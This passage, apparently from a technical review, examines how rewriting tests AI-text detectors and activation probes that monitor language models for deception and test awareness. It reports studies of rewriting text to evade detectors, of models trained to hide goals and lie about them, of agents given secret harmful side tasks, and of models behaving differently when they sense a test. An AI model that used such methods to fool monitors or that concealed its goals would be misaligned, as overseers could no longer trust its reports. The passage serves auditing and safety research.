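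Even with correct labels, the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of origin, because it has no machine-written manuscripts that went through the same editing. If editing moved a detector's scores by 0.1, that would matter little if human and machine manuscripts were still 0.8 apart, but it could change many labels if they were only 0.1 apart. The study also has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it measures sensitivity to editing, not bias between groups of writers. About two thirds of the edits combined several kinds of change, so it's hard to say whether grammar, vocabulary or sentence structure moved the scores.

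### Whether detectors share cues

Text rewritten to lower one detector's score often gets lower scores from other detectors too. The detectors could be responding to the same cue, or the rewrite could have changed several cues that each affect a different detector.

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, trained language models to produce text that Fast-DetectGPT would classify as human. On Reddit comments, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, and that of Binoculars fell from 0.66 to 0.34. Values below 0.5 mean that the detectors tended to rank human comments as more machine-like than machine ones. Both detectors measure predictability, so they plausibly respond to a shared cue. The AUROC of a third detector, which compares writing style, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, which suggests that it responds to separate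 cues.

The style detector had an advantage because it could compare each text with 100 examples from the original models. But the examples alone don't explain its success. When the researchers gave the same examples to a detector that compares meaning, it reached only 0.67 before the training and 0.66 after it.

Paraphrasing can weaken some detectors even when no detector guides the rewriting. In a separate test, asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase machine-written comments lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.59 and Binoculars' from 0.79 to 0.68, while the style detector's rose from 0.98 to 0.99. Some of the drop shared by several detectors may therefore come from rewriting in general. A better test of a shared cue is to make one controlled edit and score the edited text with several detectors, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy did with line breaks.

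### What survives rewriting

Other experiments also find that machine text keeps recognisable traces after rewriting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a response. The classifiers could still do this after another model had paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese. Summarising the responses lowered accuracy by more than 38% but left it well above chance. This suggests that the models' responses differ in content as well as wording.

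When a detector still flags a text after rewriting, the result is harder to interpret if a language model did the rewriting, because the rewrite is machine-written too. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), Mistral rewrote machine texts three times with instructions to sound more human. A RoBERTa detector still flagged 95% of the rewrites. The originals had used a wider variety of verbs than human writing, and the rewrites were even further from the human average. Only 13% of the events in the originals remained, so the rewrites weren't faithful paraphrases, and the detector may have recognised Mistral's style instead of that of the original texts.

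Rivera Soto and colleagues found that imitating particular people's writing could hide single documents even from style-based detectors, but the difference from human writing became detectable again with more documents from the same source. They recommend judging an author or account on several samples, particularly in universities, where a false accusation can do serious harm.

Epoch AI found the same weakness in single passages. When models imitated a particular author, the three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. When models were given a basic prompt, the detectors missed at most 1%.

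### When a stylistic cue is fair evidence

The line breaks in the arXiv sets are easy to identify as an artifact of collection. They came from the human texts' source files and the machine texts' delivery format, so they would disappear if someone collected the same texts differently. Voznyuk and Grabovoy call cues like this spurious and consider differences in word choice legitimate.

It is less clear whether detectors should use formatting that the model itself produces. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a detector of machine-written peer reviews that responded to double colons after bold headings. This feature appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. The paper argues that a quirk consistent across contexts may be good evidence, and that people should be able to decide case by case, though some researchers would exclude all formatting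 cues. Deciding whether to use the double colons requires reviews generated with different prompts, since the pattern might come from one set of instructions and not from GPT-4o in general.

A cue's value also depends on who else uses it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{machine}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{human}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{machine})}{P(\text{human})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{machine})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{human})}.$$

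Suppose that a university's students include native and non-native speakers, that machines wrote 10% of the essays submitted by each group, and that a certain phrase occurs in 60% of those machine-written essays. If the phrase also occurs in 2% of the essays that native speakers wrote themselves, a native speaker's essay containing it has a 77% chance of being machine-written. If it occurs in 20% of the essays that non-native speakers wrote themselves, the chance for that group is only 25%. A cue that really comes from language models can therefore still be unfair to some writers.

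A legitimate cue can even point the wrong way on some texts. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate authors such as Jane Austen and Mark Twain. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary ChatGPT text but only 0.09 to 0.33 on the imitations, depending on the model, so it usually rated the real authors' writing as more machine-like than the imitations. On imitations of bloggers by larger models, it scored between 0.58 and 0.99. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversals to features whose association with machine text is reversed in imitations. Famous books may also be unusually predictable to the language models inside these detectors because they were probably in the training data.

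*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that its detector had learned features of the machine texts in its training data rather than features of machine-written text in general. An auditor can check how far this applies to another detector by removing possible cues in stages. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses such a sequence to study how to identify the model behind a text. It strips headings, lists and other layout, then punctuation and capitals, and separately paraphrases either about a third of the sentences or the whole response. If a detector's scores collapse when only the layout is removed, the detector was probably relying mostly on layout. To test the cues that remain, the auditor still needs texts from new models and prompts, and human texts from the people the detector will judge.

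## What rewriting shows about monitors that read a model's activations

Some monitors, most of them probes, read a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Rewriting can test these monitors too, because rewording a text changes the activations. Researchers have mainly studied probes meant to detect deception or a model's awareness of being tested, and many that looked accurate turned out to respond to role-play, instructions or layout.

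### How researchers train a probe

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train a deception probe. Researchers tell a language model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the start of its answer, such as "The blue whale is the". They record the activations for each token at one layer and train a logistic regression to predict from them which instruction the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't learn whether the statement was true. They score a new answer by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens.

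Both classes contain the same facts, so the probe can't separate them by topic. But it can separate them by anything else that differs between the two instructions, and an intention to deceive is only one possibility.

A very simple probe shows how this happens. As before, let $T$ be 1 if a text has the target property and $N$ be 1 if it has a cue. Suppose the property adds a vector $a$ to the activations and the cue adds a vector $b$:

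$$h = T\,a + N\,b + \text{noise}.$$

Some researchers build a probe by subtracting the average activations of the negative texts from those of the positive ones. The result is

$$w = a + c\,b,$$

where $c$ is the share of positive training texts with the cue minus the share of negative ones with it. The probe's score for a new text is $w \cdot h$. If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, then apart from the noise

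$$\frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert a \rVert^2} = T + \alpha N, \qquad \alpha = c\,\frac{\lVert b \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

This has the same form as the faulty score in Klein's comparison, and it shows where $\alpha$ comes from. Suppose $b$ is twice as long as $a$, and the cue occurs in 90% of the positive training texts and 10% of the negative ones. Then $c = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 3.2$, so a new text with only the cue scores 3.2 and one with only the property scores 1. If the cue is equally common in both classes, $c = 0$ and the score depends only on the property. Real activations are messier and logistic regression sets its weights differently, but the same kind of training data can also cause it to give weight to the cue.

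### Honest texts that sound deceptive

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Llama 3.3 70B, one using honest and dishonest instructions and the other using role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. The new tests put false or deceptive-sounding content in honest situations. In one, the model plays an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The answers mislead nobody in the conversation, so every flag counts as a false positive.

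| Task | Instruction probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, reciting a line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a supplied lie, translating one | under 36% | under 36% |

The recital, paraphrase and translation tasks all start from deceptive answers in the same role-play dataset. Both probes flagged at least 87% of the lies that the model recited but less than 36% of those it paraphrased. The probes seem sensitive to exact wording, but the published examples also differ in other ways. The paraphrase begins with "Here's a paraphrased version of the response" and ends by explaining the result, and the translation also includes a comment. Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole answer, so these plainly honest sentences may have lowered the average.

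The personas have a similar problem. In the printed examples, the peasant claims that the human eye can see evil spirits, while the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. The probes may have flagged fewer of the alien's answers because more of them were true.

These results are good evidence that the two probes can't distinguish a lie from an actor's line. The probes could be responding to false content, role-play or deception as a topic, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show which. False positive rates also depend on the threshold, so real lies might still have scored higher than the recited ones. The instruction probe was also trained on unfinished statements but tested on complete answers.

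### When a persona has false beliefs

When a model plays a medieval peasant who sincerely describes evil spirits, its statements are honest by Gupta and colleagues' definition. They would be lies by the definition in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which compares what the model says with what it says in its default role as an assistant. The paper uses this definition because a falsehood can harm users whatever role the model is playing. The role-play probe's 96% flag rate for the peasant is therefore a failure by Gupta and colleagues' definition but largely a success by the other, so an auditor has to choose a definition before counting errors.

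von Klinski and colleagues gave three language models 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered every question twice, once truthfully as the default assistant and once falsely in character. People reviewed the resulting 8,916 answers. The researchers then tested eight published probes, plus a version of one that they had adapted to conversations.

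At first, each answer followed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that had produced it, so a probe could separate the answers just by distinguishing "You are a helpful assistant" from "You are a staunch flat-earther". The researchers removed this cue by placing both answers after the persona's prompt, without changing the wording of the true answer.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, a probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

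| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts, in conversations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
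| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The formatting test separates truth from obedience to instructions. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores both "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test, and the exception gave reversed scores on the persona answers with separate prompts. Another test made false answers more probable than true ones, and a third gave a persona a private false belief without telling the model to express it. Several probes failed these tests too.

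von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions, which would help explain the errors on personas. But the probe with the worst formatting score, 0.032, still reached 0.901 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. A true answer breaks that prompt too, so a probe that responded to obedience in general should have failed. Obeying a rule about brackets and staying in character may look quite different in a model's activations.

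Other cues must also be involved. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all three special tests almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.171 on answers with the same persona prompt.

The new probe was trained on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. This training data separated truth from obedience and probability, so the probe's perfect scores on the special tests are not surprising. Its results on the personas are more convincing, because they were not in its training data and its AUROC was still at least 0.900 on all three models.

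### The choice of training instruction

If probes pick up whatever differs between their training instructions, changing the instructions should change their performance a lot. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the facts explained 2.5%, the layer 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

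These shares depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each factor. On Gemma, for instance, they tried only three layers. But the result was nearly the same on two models, so an auditor should treat the training instruction as a major design choice.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that the probes must be detecting an intention to deceive, because changing the facts made so little difference. But each probe's data paired the same facts with both instructions, so the facts never helped predict the label. The result fits equally well with probes that detect role-play or some other side effect of the instructions.

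One of their examples supports this less favourable reading. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company even if that means leaving things out. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX, and the model answers truthfully. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the link with obedience that von Klinski and colleagues found.

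A probe can work better when the instructions used to train it match the expected kind of deception. On questions where a model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, while a probe trained on instructions about pressure scored 0.697. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. The 0.797 is too optimistic because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same dataset. When they used held-out examples to choose one probe for all ten datasets, it averaged 0.721.

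### More varied training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with a far larger training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples. They also controlled for length and number of messages, so that a probe couldn't easily use either as a shortcut. Many transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the set includes all four combinations of honest and deceptive answers to the original and follow-up questions. A probe that looked only at the original answer would do badly on these transcripts.

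Hollinsworth and colleagues often score a new transcript by adding a similar question, trying both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply, and taking the difference between the two probe scores. Any feature of the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out.

One test gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something harmful as well. On two benchmarks of this kind, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, while the best monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap could be much larger at a threshold with 1% false positives, where a probe on one agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor did. Steps that the agent took before starting the secret task counted as harmless, so a probe couldn't do well just by detecting the secret instructions.

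This comparison measures only accuracy, so a text monitor with a high score could still be relying on particular words. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* came close to testing this, but it reworded the user's request rather than the agent's actions. An auditor could compare the two kinds of monitor directly by giving both the same transcripts before and after an edit to a single cue, along with placebo versions.

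Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probe on eight versions of a model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. For five of the eight, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997, while the lowest score was 0.63. Wording in the visible text is even less likely to explain this result, because the same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another.

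The probe might just detect that the denial mentions something the model saw often in training, but results from one of the eight versions of the model make this less likely. That version promotes a fictional company only when its system prompt says the user is a business customer. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to these customers, but only 2% of similar denials to users on the free plan. Comparing how likely the model was to answer yes or no to "Did you respond truthfully?" worked about as well as a probe across the eight versions, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

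The wording of the follow-up question still mattered for small models. On the smallest, changing it moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33, compared with at most 0.06 on models of the same family with at least 9 billion parameters. Broader questions also caused false positives in long agent runs, so for those runs the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. They list false positives as a possible problem in real use.

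The probes' accuracy kept rising with the number of training examples, up to the full set. But even the smaller samples included all 28 families, so this shows that more examples help, not necessarily that more kinds of example would. It is also unknown whether the probes would flag sarcasm or an actor's lines.

### Benchmark questions and ordinary requests

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. To study this, researchers train probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The test prompts usually come from benchmarks, with a fixed layout and often multiple-choice answers, while the ordinary prompts come from chats. Format is therefore almost perfectly correlated with the label, so $c$ in the earlier formula is close to 1.

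Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design. Devbunova told DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to rewrite real user prompts as benchmark questions while keeping their purpose and not mentioning a test. The test prompts without benchmark formatting were the opening lines of conversations from a benchmark of dialogue reasoning. The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as a test. The standard probe was trained on only the first and last kinds, and the balanced probe on all four.

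| Prompts | Format | Intended label | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | benchmark | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | benchmark | ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue benchmark | free-form | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Original user prompts | free-form | ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe followed the format in every row. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets, so length is an unlikely explanation. As a control, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the same user prompts in formal, academic language but left them free-form. The probe classified almost none of these rewrites as tests, so neither the rewriter nor the formal tone explains the 94.5%. Some benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the flag rate from between 55% and 70%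 to about 94%.

Whether the 94.5% are errors depends on what the probe should detect. Whether a prompt is a test depends on who sent it and why, which nobody can know for certain from its text. A user's question with four answer options added looks like a test to a person too. If the probe is meant to detect whether the model itself treats the prompt as a test, it could be right. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to the same Llama model and asked it to classify them. The model identified over 90% of the real benchmark questions as tests but almost none of the rewritten user prompts as ordinary use, so it was misled in the same way as the standard probe.

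The balanced probe's 7.2% is a large improvement, but it doesn't establish that the probe had learned what a test is. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources, so it could have learned to recognise each source, for example by DeepSeek-V3's style or the short lines from the dialogue benchmark. The dialogue lines are also a weak substitute for informal tests, since a single opening line may contain no task.

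A further result supports this doubt. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as tests. The model may not have recognised them as tests either, but a probe that had learned the general difference between tests and other prompts should probably have flagged some of them.

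### A loop guided by a probe

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) ran one round of a paraphrase loop on 371 role-play prompts. They used a published probe on Llama 3.3 70B that gives higher scores to prompts resembling ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each prompt seven times to sound more like a real request, and the researchers kept the rewrite with the highest probe score, or the original if no rewrite scored higher. The share of prompts above the probe's threshold rose from 14.8% to 26.4% (from about 55 prompts to 98).

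Keeping the best of seven versions raises scores even without a real cue. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.013 would be enough to produce the average gain of 0.017 that Xiong and colleagues report. In their control condition, which changed the sentences at random, 15.1% of prompts scored above the threshold. But they describe it as having no optimisation and don't mention keeping the best of seven, so it doesn't measure the effect of selection. A fair control would put ordinary paraphrases through the same selection.

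The rewrites also changed what the prompts asked for. In one original, the model plays an employee who wants to spread false rumours about a rival, and it has to answer a colleague's question in that role. In the rewrite, the employee describes the situation and asks "what should I say" to reinforce negative views of the rival. The model now has to advise the employee instead of speaking as them, and the rewrite no longer says that the rumours are false. The switch to asking for advice followed from the instructions, which told Claude to turn each question into one the narrator asks and gave "what should I say when ...?" as an example.

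The changed request makes the loop's most striking result hard to interpret. After rewriting, the share of deceptive answers fell for all six models tested, by an average of 25 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues' table shows the largest fall for Llama 3.3 70B, at 39.1 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 35.6. The abstract wrongly gives Claude Opus 4.1 the largest fall, at 29.1 points, and the text gives Gemini's figure for Llama.

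Xiong and colleagues conclude that models behave more honestly when a prompt seems less like a test. They checked all the rewrites by hand and judged that the intent was unchanged, but one printed example keeps the situation and changes the task. In the original, a manager asks an employee why a deadline was missed, and Claude, playing the employee, invents technical problems. In the rewrite, the employee asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommends honesty. Giving honest advice is a different behaviour from refusing to play a dishonest character, so isolating the effect of a test-like prompt would require both versions to ask for the same thing, such as the employee's reply to the manager.

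### Why other results point away from format

Nayan and colleagues conclude that the internal signal for tests persists when the format changes, which seems to contradict Devbunova. They trained probes on ten Gemma models and tested the probes on prompts about whether developers were overseeing the model. Across three modified versions of these prompts, the average AUROC changed by at most 0.021, although individual results changed by as much as 0.137. On one model, a separate probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.98 while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%.

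The researchers added the same fixed text to each prompt without changing the original, so the prompts weren't reformatted in Devbunova's sense. One version asked for answers in a set data format, and the other two began by telling the model that it was in a test. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it doesn't change if the added text raises every score by the same amount.

A monitor's labels can still change a lot when its AUROC doesn't. Suppose ordinary prompts score 0.3, test prompts score 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. If the added text raises every score by 0.3, the test prompts still rank above the ordinary ones, so the AUROC remains perfect, but the monitor now flags every ordinary prompt. Devbunova's edit was different because it gave ordinary prompts the one feature that had separated them from test prompts in training.

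When Nayan and colleagues ran their Gemma probes on Devbunova's prompts, the probes did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer. They chose that layer from as many as 47 after seeing the scores, which inflates the figures. The average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. The two papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, because probes can tolerate text added to every prompt and still do badly when format no longer matches the label.

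*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) suggests that the cues a model uses to recognise a test depend on its size. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to decide whether a prompt was a test and explain why, and another language model sorted the reasons. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, at least 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details such as placeholder names. In the two largest models, with about 12 and 14 billion parameters, the share was 60% to 66%. These two models more often recognised a known benchmark or inferred the purpose of the prompt.

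Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the decision in two models of the same family. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. This is consistent with a shift towards context, but a layout that runs through a whole prompt could also spread the contributions over many tokens.

These results describe the models' stated reasons and final decisions, and a probe on one of these models could rely on something else. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Their prompt also asked the models to point out "specific structural or semantic evidence", which may have encouraged comments about formatting.

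If larger models rely less on format, they should do better on Devbunova's prompts. Nayan and colleagues found no clear sign of this when they asked models directly. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did best, with an AUROC of 0.622, while Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508 and Qwen3 8B 0.459. Both papers studied models that are small by current standards, so larger ones could still rely less on format. One could test this directly by training balanced probes on models of several sizes, then evaluating them on tests and ordinary requests from new sources, each in both formats.

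## Comparing the cues with what interpretability finds

A paraphrase loop uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs. Interpretability methods estimate which words matter to the score, or examine the numbers inside the model. A cue is more credible if both approaches find it, but they measure different things, so their results can differ even when both are correct.

### What each method measures

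LIME and SHAP are widely used methods that give each word in a text an importance score. LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the classifier on what is left, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the remaining words. SHAP estimates how much a word adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. With only two cues, "you" and an exclamation mark, the SHAP value of "you" is

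$$\phi_{\text{you}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(s_{\text{you}} - s_{\text{neither}}) + (s_{\text{both}} - s_{!})\bigr].$$

In the earlier invented example, emails scored 0.20 with neither cue and 0.62 with both. With backup cues, either cue alone gave 0.60. With joint cues, "you" alone gave 0.22 and the exclamation mark alone gave 0.21.

| | Fall in score when "you" is removed from an email with both cues | SHAP value of "you" |
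|---|---|---|
| Backup cues | 0.02 | 0.210 |
| Joint cues | 0.41 | 0.215 |

SHAP gives the word almost the same value in both cases, but removing it has very different effects. An auditor who compared the SHAP value with the effect of a single rewrite would see a disagreement, although both figures are correct.

Word scores also don't explain why a word matters. If "thorough" has a high score, the classifier might be responding to that word, to praise, or to a formal style. Rewriting can separate these possibilities, for example by replacing "thorough" with equally strong but informal praise.

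Probes and sparse autoencoders show what information a model's activations contain. Ablation measures the effect of a single autoencoder feature by setting it to zero and recalculating the output. Rewriting the text measures the combined effect of all the internal features it changes.

### Information that a classifier has but doesn't use

A probe can read a property from a classifier's activations even if the property has no effect on the score. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. Abuse adds 1 to the first number and the word "you" adds 3 to the second, and the classifier's score is

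$$s = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2 .$$

A probe can detect "you" from $h_2$ with the same accuracy whatever the weights are. But removing the word lowers the score by 0.6 if $v_2 = 0.2$ and doesn't change it if $v_2 = 0$.

Real models can also encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found. This isn't surprising. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the input fully constrains the activations of a deterministic model. Many properties of a text will therefore leave some trace in the activations.

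*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict the right answer from a language model's final layer, using trials in which the model had answered wrongly. The probe was correct 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The right answer was therefore usually present just before the output, but the model hadn't used it.

A better test removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an early version of this test, amnesic probing, which showed that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the property it detects matters to the task. The paper also warns that a sparse autoencoder feature can be easy to interpret without affecting the output.

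### Turning a detector into a list of described features

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison between internal features and rewriting. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to detect AI-written text. They then trained sparse autoencoders on four of its layers, with 16,384 features per layer.

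A second language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read ten snippets for each feature and described in at most 20 words what seemed to activate it. To check the description, Gemini used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 other snippets. The description's score was the rank correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual responses, and the researchers kept only features whose descriptions scored above a threshold, such as 0.7.

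They then trained a logistic regression on the remaining features. If $h_i$ is the highest value of feature $i$ anywhere in the text, the log-odds that a machine wrote the text are

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i h_i .$$

For one review written by Llama, the features that pointed to a machine added 3.71, those that pointed to a human subtracted 0.43, and the constant $b$ was −0.37. The total of 2.91 corresponds to a 95% probability that a machine wrote the review. The largest contributions came from the word "thorough" and from "written" in descriptions of the paper's quality.

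Dugan and colleagues define a feature's importance as the change in $z$ when the feature is set to zero. In the new logistic regression, the importance of feature $i$ is exactly $w_i h_i$, but the original detector may give the feature more or less influence.

The two classifiers are about equally accurate. On texts from the same collection as the training data, the original detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and the converted one 0.992. On a separate test set, the figures were 0.856 and 0.824. But similar accuracy doesn't prove they follow the same rules, as McCoy and colleagues showed by training a hundred versions of BERT.

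The researchers also built two classifiers from Gemma's activations before any detector training. One used existing autoencoders, and the other used autoencoders adapted to the texts in the detection task. These classifiers can reveal differences between human and machine writing, but not what the trained detector uses.

### Removing one feature at a time

To test the importance scores, Dugan and colleagues took 500 human and 500 machine texts from each of two collections: a set of peer reviews, and COLING, which covers many kinds of text, from essays to product reviews. For up to 50 features in each text, they gave Gemini the feature's description and asked it to remove that feature while changing as little else as possible. They then compared each feature's average importance with the average effect of rewriting the text to remove it.

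The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on COLING. The direction of the effect agreed for 89% to 99% of features on peer reviews and 60% to 81% on COLING.

A correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 sounds like close agreement about how much each feature matters, but much of it can come from direction alone. Suppose half the features point to a machine and half to a human. If rewriting always moves the score in the predicted direction but by a random amount, the rank correlation is already 0.75. If the direction is right for a share $q$ of the features, it is about

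$$0.75\,(2q-1).$$

For the converted detector on peer reviews, directions agreed for 93.9% of features. By this formula, direction alone would give a correlation of 0.66, and the actual correlation was 0.69. With only well-described features, the formula gives 0.74 and the actual correlation was 0.80. The importance scores therefore predicted direction very well, but there is less evidence that they predicted size. That evidence is stronger for the classifiers built from the original Gemma, where the correlation reached 0.81 but direction alone would give only 0.59.

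Unintended changes are another problem. In the rewritten reviews, the target feature of the converted detector moved by 0.74 of its typical value, and the other active features moved by an average of 0.14. Because about 50 features affect the score of a typical review, the others together moved by almost seven times a typical value. Some of these changes will have cancelled out, but their total effect could easily exceed the target's.

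The experiment had no placebo edit in which Gemini reworded a text without removing a listed feature. This omission matters especially for the human texts, because Gemini's rewrites may have made them sound more machine-written. If every rewrite had raised the score by the same amount, the rank correlation would not have changed, but the number of features whose removal moved the score in the predicted direction could have. Rewriting each text twice, as in RATE, would be another way to control for Gemini's style.

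The correlation seemed to be higher for features with better descriptions. Among 124 features of the converted detector, it was 0.78 for those with the lowest description scores and 0.87 for those with the highest. These groups contained only 44 and 29 features, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Whether the feature list is complete

In a second test, Dugan and colleagues asked Gemini to make 2,500 machine-written texts from each collection look human to the classifiers. Some prompts were generic, while others listed the ten features that contributed most toward each label. In the last condition, Gemini could revise a text up to three times, with an updated list each time. The table shows how many of the texts originally flagged as machine-written were labeled human after rewriting.

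| Classifier | Texts | Plain request | General advice about AI style | Feature list, one round | Feature list, up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | COLING | 5.3% | 12.6% | 28.1% | 55.1% |
| Original Gemma, adapted autoencoders | COLING | 6.3% | 11.1% | 26.9% | 52.6% |
| Converted detector | COLING | 8.7% | 20.7% | 34.2% | 63.2% |
| Original Gemma | reviews by Llama | 0.6% | 15.2% | 23.0% | 59.7% |
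| Original Gemma, adapted autoencoders | reviews by Llama | 0.1% | 13.2% | 3.4% | 21.8% |
| Converted detector | reviews by Llama | 0.6% | 30.9% | 62.5% | 97.1% |

The paper's main text gives a success rate of "60-100%" for three rounds, but its detailed results, which include a further test on reviews by GPT-4o, range from 19.7% to 97.1%. The 8.7% often used for comparison is the highest rate for the plain request only, but general advice about AI style changed up to 30.9% of labels.

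Comparing one plain request with three guided rounds also exaggerates the value of the feature list, because extra rounds help by themselves. In the fairer one-round comparison, the feature list usually did better than general advice, but on Llama's reviews it did much worse for the classifier with adapted autoencoders (3.4% against 13.2%). The researchers attribute this to the classifier spreading its evidence over about 150 features, too many for a list of ten to cover.

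Dugan and colleagues suggest that the lists are relatively complete, because rewriting the listed features changed the label instead of revealing new signs of machine writing. They say this isn't definitive proof, and there are good reasons to doubt their conclusion.

The rewrites targeted the converted classifiers, whose scores are by definition the sum of their features and a constant, so their full feature lists include everything that affects the score. The researchers would have to run the same rewrites through the original detector to find out whether it uses something else.

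A label can also change while a lot of evidence remains, since the score only has to fall below the threshold. On COLING, three rounds of paraphrasing changed 63.2% of the converted detector's labels, but its AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, so it still usually gave a rewritten machine text a higher score than a human one. Gemini could also strengthen features associated with human writing, so a changed label doesn't mean it removed the signs of machine writing.

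### Whether the rewrites kept the meaning

The prompts told Gemini to preserve the meaning, but the researchers measured only the share of words that had changed, which averaged between 11% and 38% after three rounds. A small edit can still reverse a text's meaning, as in one of Frias's examples, where "withhold" became "administer".

Text rewritten by Gemini is still machine-written, so this kind of classifier is wrong to label it "human" even if its meaning has changed. But a change in meaning makes it harder to identify why the label changed. If Gemini replaced a vague compliment with a specific criticism, the score might have fallen because of the criticism and not because a listed phrase had disappeared. An auditor could check whether a sample of the rewrites kept the original meaning, then recalculate the feature correlations using only those that did.

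### Features from a model that isn't a detector

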